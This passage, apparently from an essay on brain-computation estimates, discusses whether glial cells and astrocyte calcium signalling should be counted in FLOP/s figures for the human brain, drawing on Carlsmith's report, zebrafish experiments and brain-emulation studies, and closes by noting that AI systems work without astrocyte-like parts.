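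Carlsmith interviewed two neuroscientists who gave different reasons for not worrying about glia. One of them, Konrad Kording, thought glia would double the computation required, which hardly mattered when the estimates were probably wrong by many orders of magnitude anyway. The middle case of 100 compartments per astrocyte also doubles the best guess, but the match is partly luck. There are about as many glia as neurons, so the total would double if each glial cell computed as much as a neuron. If only astrocytes counted, the factor would be about 1.2 to 1.5. Kording's point about uncertainty is stronger, because the baseline budget alone spans a factor of 10,000.

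Anthony Zador said that glia were very important for understanding disease but not for computing in the brain. The zebrafish experiments are good evidence against this as a general claim, since the fish's glia do perform a computation, though a very small one. Zador made a better argument about chemical messengers that reach wide areas of the brain, which he thought could be very important to how a model works and still add little to the computation it requires. That description also fits the fish's glial signal almost exactly.

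Carlsmith considered the evidence that glia play some role in information processing fairly strong, but saw no initial reason to think that modeling this role would take substantially more computation than modeling neurons and learning. Experiments since 2020 have strengthened the evidence for such a role, especially those on glutamate release, fear memory and giving-up behavior in zebrafish. They do much less to test his view of the computation required, because none of them measured how many separate calcium values the brain's performance depends on.

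One of Carlsmith's reservations now looks less serious. He noted that astrocytes may connect to more cells than neurons do, and cited the claim that a human astrocyte covers about two million synapses. The more believable figure is 5,000 to 50,000, which is still about five times the number per neuron but far below two million.

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* takes the opposite view. It estimates the brain's computing power at 10^16 FLOP/s and suggests that including signal integration in dendrites, and then slower chemical and glial processes, would raise the estimate by orders of magnitude. That is plausible for all these processes together, since one detailed neuron model implies about 2×10^21 FLOP/s. Astrocyte calcium alone would have this effect only if modeled in very fine detail. With 100 compartments per astrocyte, calcium would add only 10 percent to the 10^16 estimate. Even 1,000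 compartments with 100 updates per second would add 10^17 FLOP/s, or one order of magnitude. Raising the estimate by two orders of magnitude would take close to one compartment per synapse, updated as many as 100 times per second.

### Do brain-emulation reports count glia?

Recent work on brain emulation mostly leaves the question open. Zanichelli and colleagues say a "minimal brain emulation" needs, among other things, an accurate map of connections, neurons with several compartments and diverse cell types, "possibly including non-neuronal cells".

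Their hardware estimates for a mouse allow 0.3 million FLOP/s for each neuron with no internal structure and 4 million for each neuron with five compartments. Applying those figures to 86 billion human neurons gives about 2.6×10^16 to 3.4×10^17 FLOP/s. Astrocytes with 100 compartments, updated 10 times per second, would add a negligible 0.3 to 4 percent. With 1,000 compartments updated 100 times per second, they would add between 30 percent and nearly four times the original figure, so leaving them out could be a serious mistake.

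The largest simulations don't help here. The model with as many neurons as a human brain ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe it only in terms of neurons, synapses and the receptors between them. A commenter on an Asimov Press article wrote that "basically no computational brain models simulate glia", and that data on glia are even scarcer than data on neurons. The first claim is too strong for small networks, as the Jülich benchmark shows, but it seems about right for whole-brain models.

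Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting very detailed data on small animals first, then using them to find out which features an emulation needs. The larval zebrafish is an obvious candidate for testing glia. Researchers could build a model of its brain without glia and see whether the simulated fish still gives up when swimming fails. If it doesn't, they could add a single calcium value for the hindbrain, then split it into finer and finer compartments until the behavior matched. This would measure how much detail a model needs to reproduce one behavior, which blocking the signal in a live fish cannot do.

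### AI systems without astrocytes

Artificial neural networks can hold conversations, write software and prove theorems. Their basic units are simple and include nothing that resembles an astrocyte's calcium chemistry. A machine therefore doesn't need to simulate astrocytes to do at least some of the things people do.

AI systems can work without astrocytes, but astrocytes may still do a lot in a brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) calls modern AI architectures fundamentally different from brains, and Shiller likewise says that brains operate on very different principles from even neural networks. Studying AI systems therefore can't show how much astrocytes do in a brain.

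An AI system may also do a job that researchers have proposed for astrocytes without having an astrocyte-like part. For example, one theory assigns the division step in a transformer's attention calculation to an astrocyte, but a transformer does that division with ordinary arithmetic.
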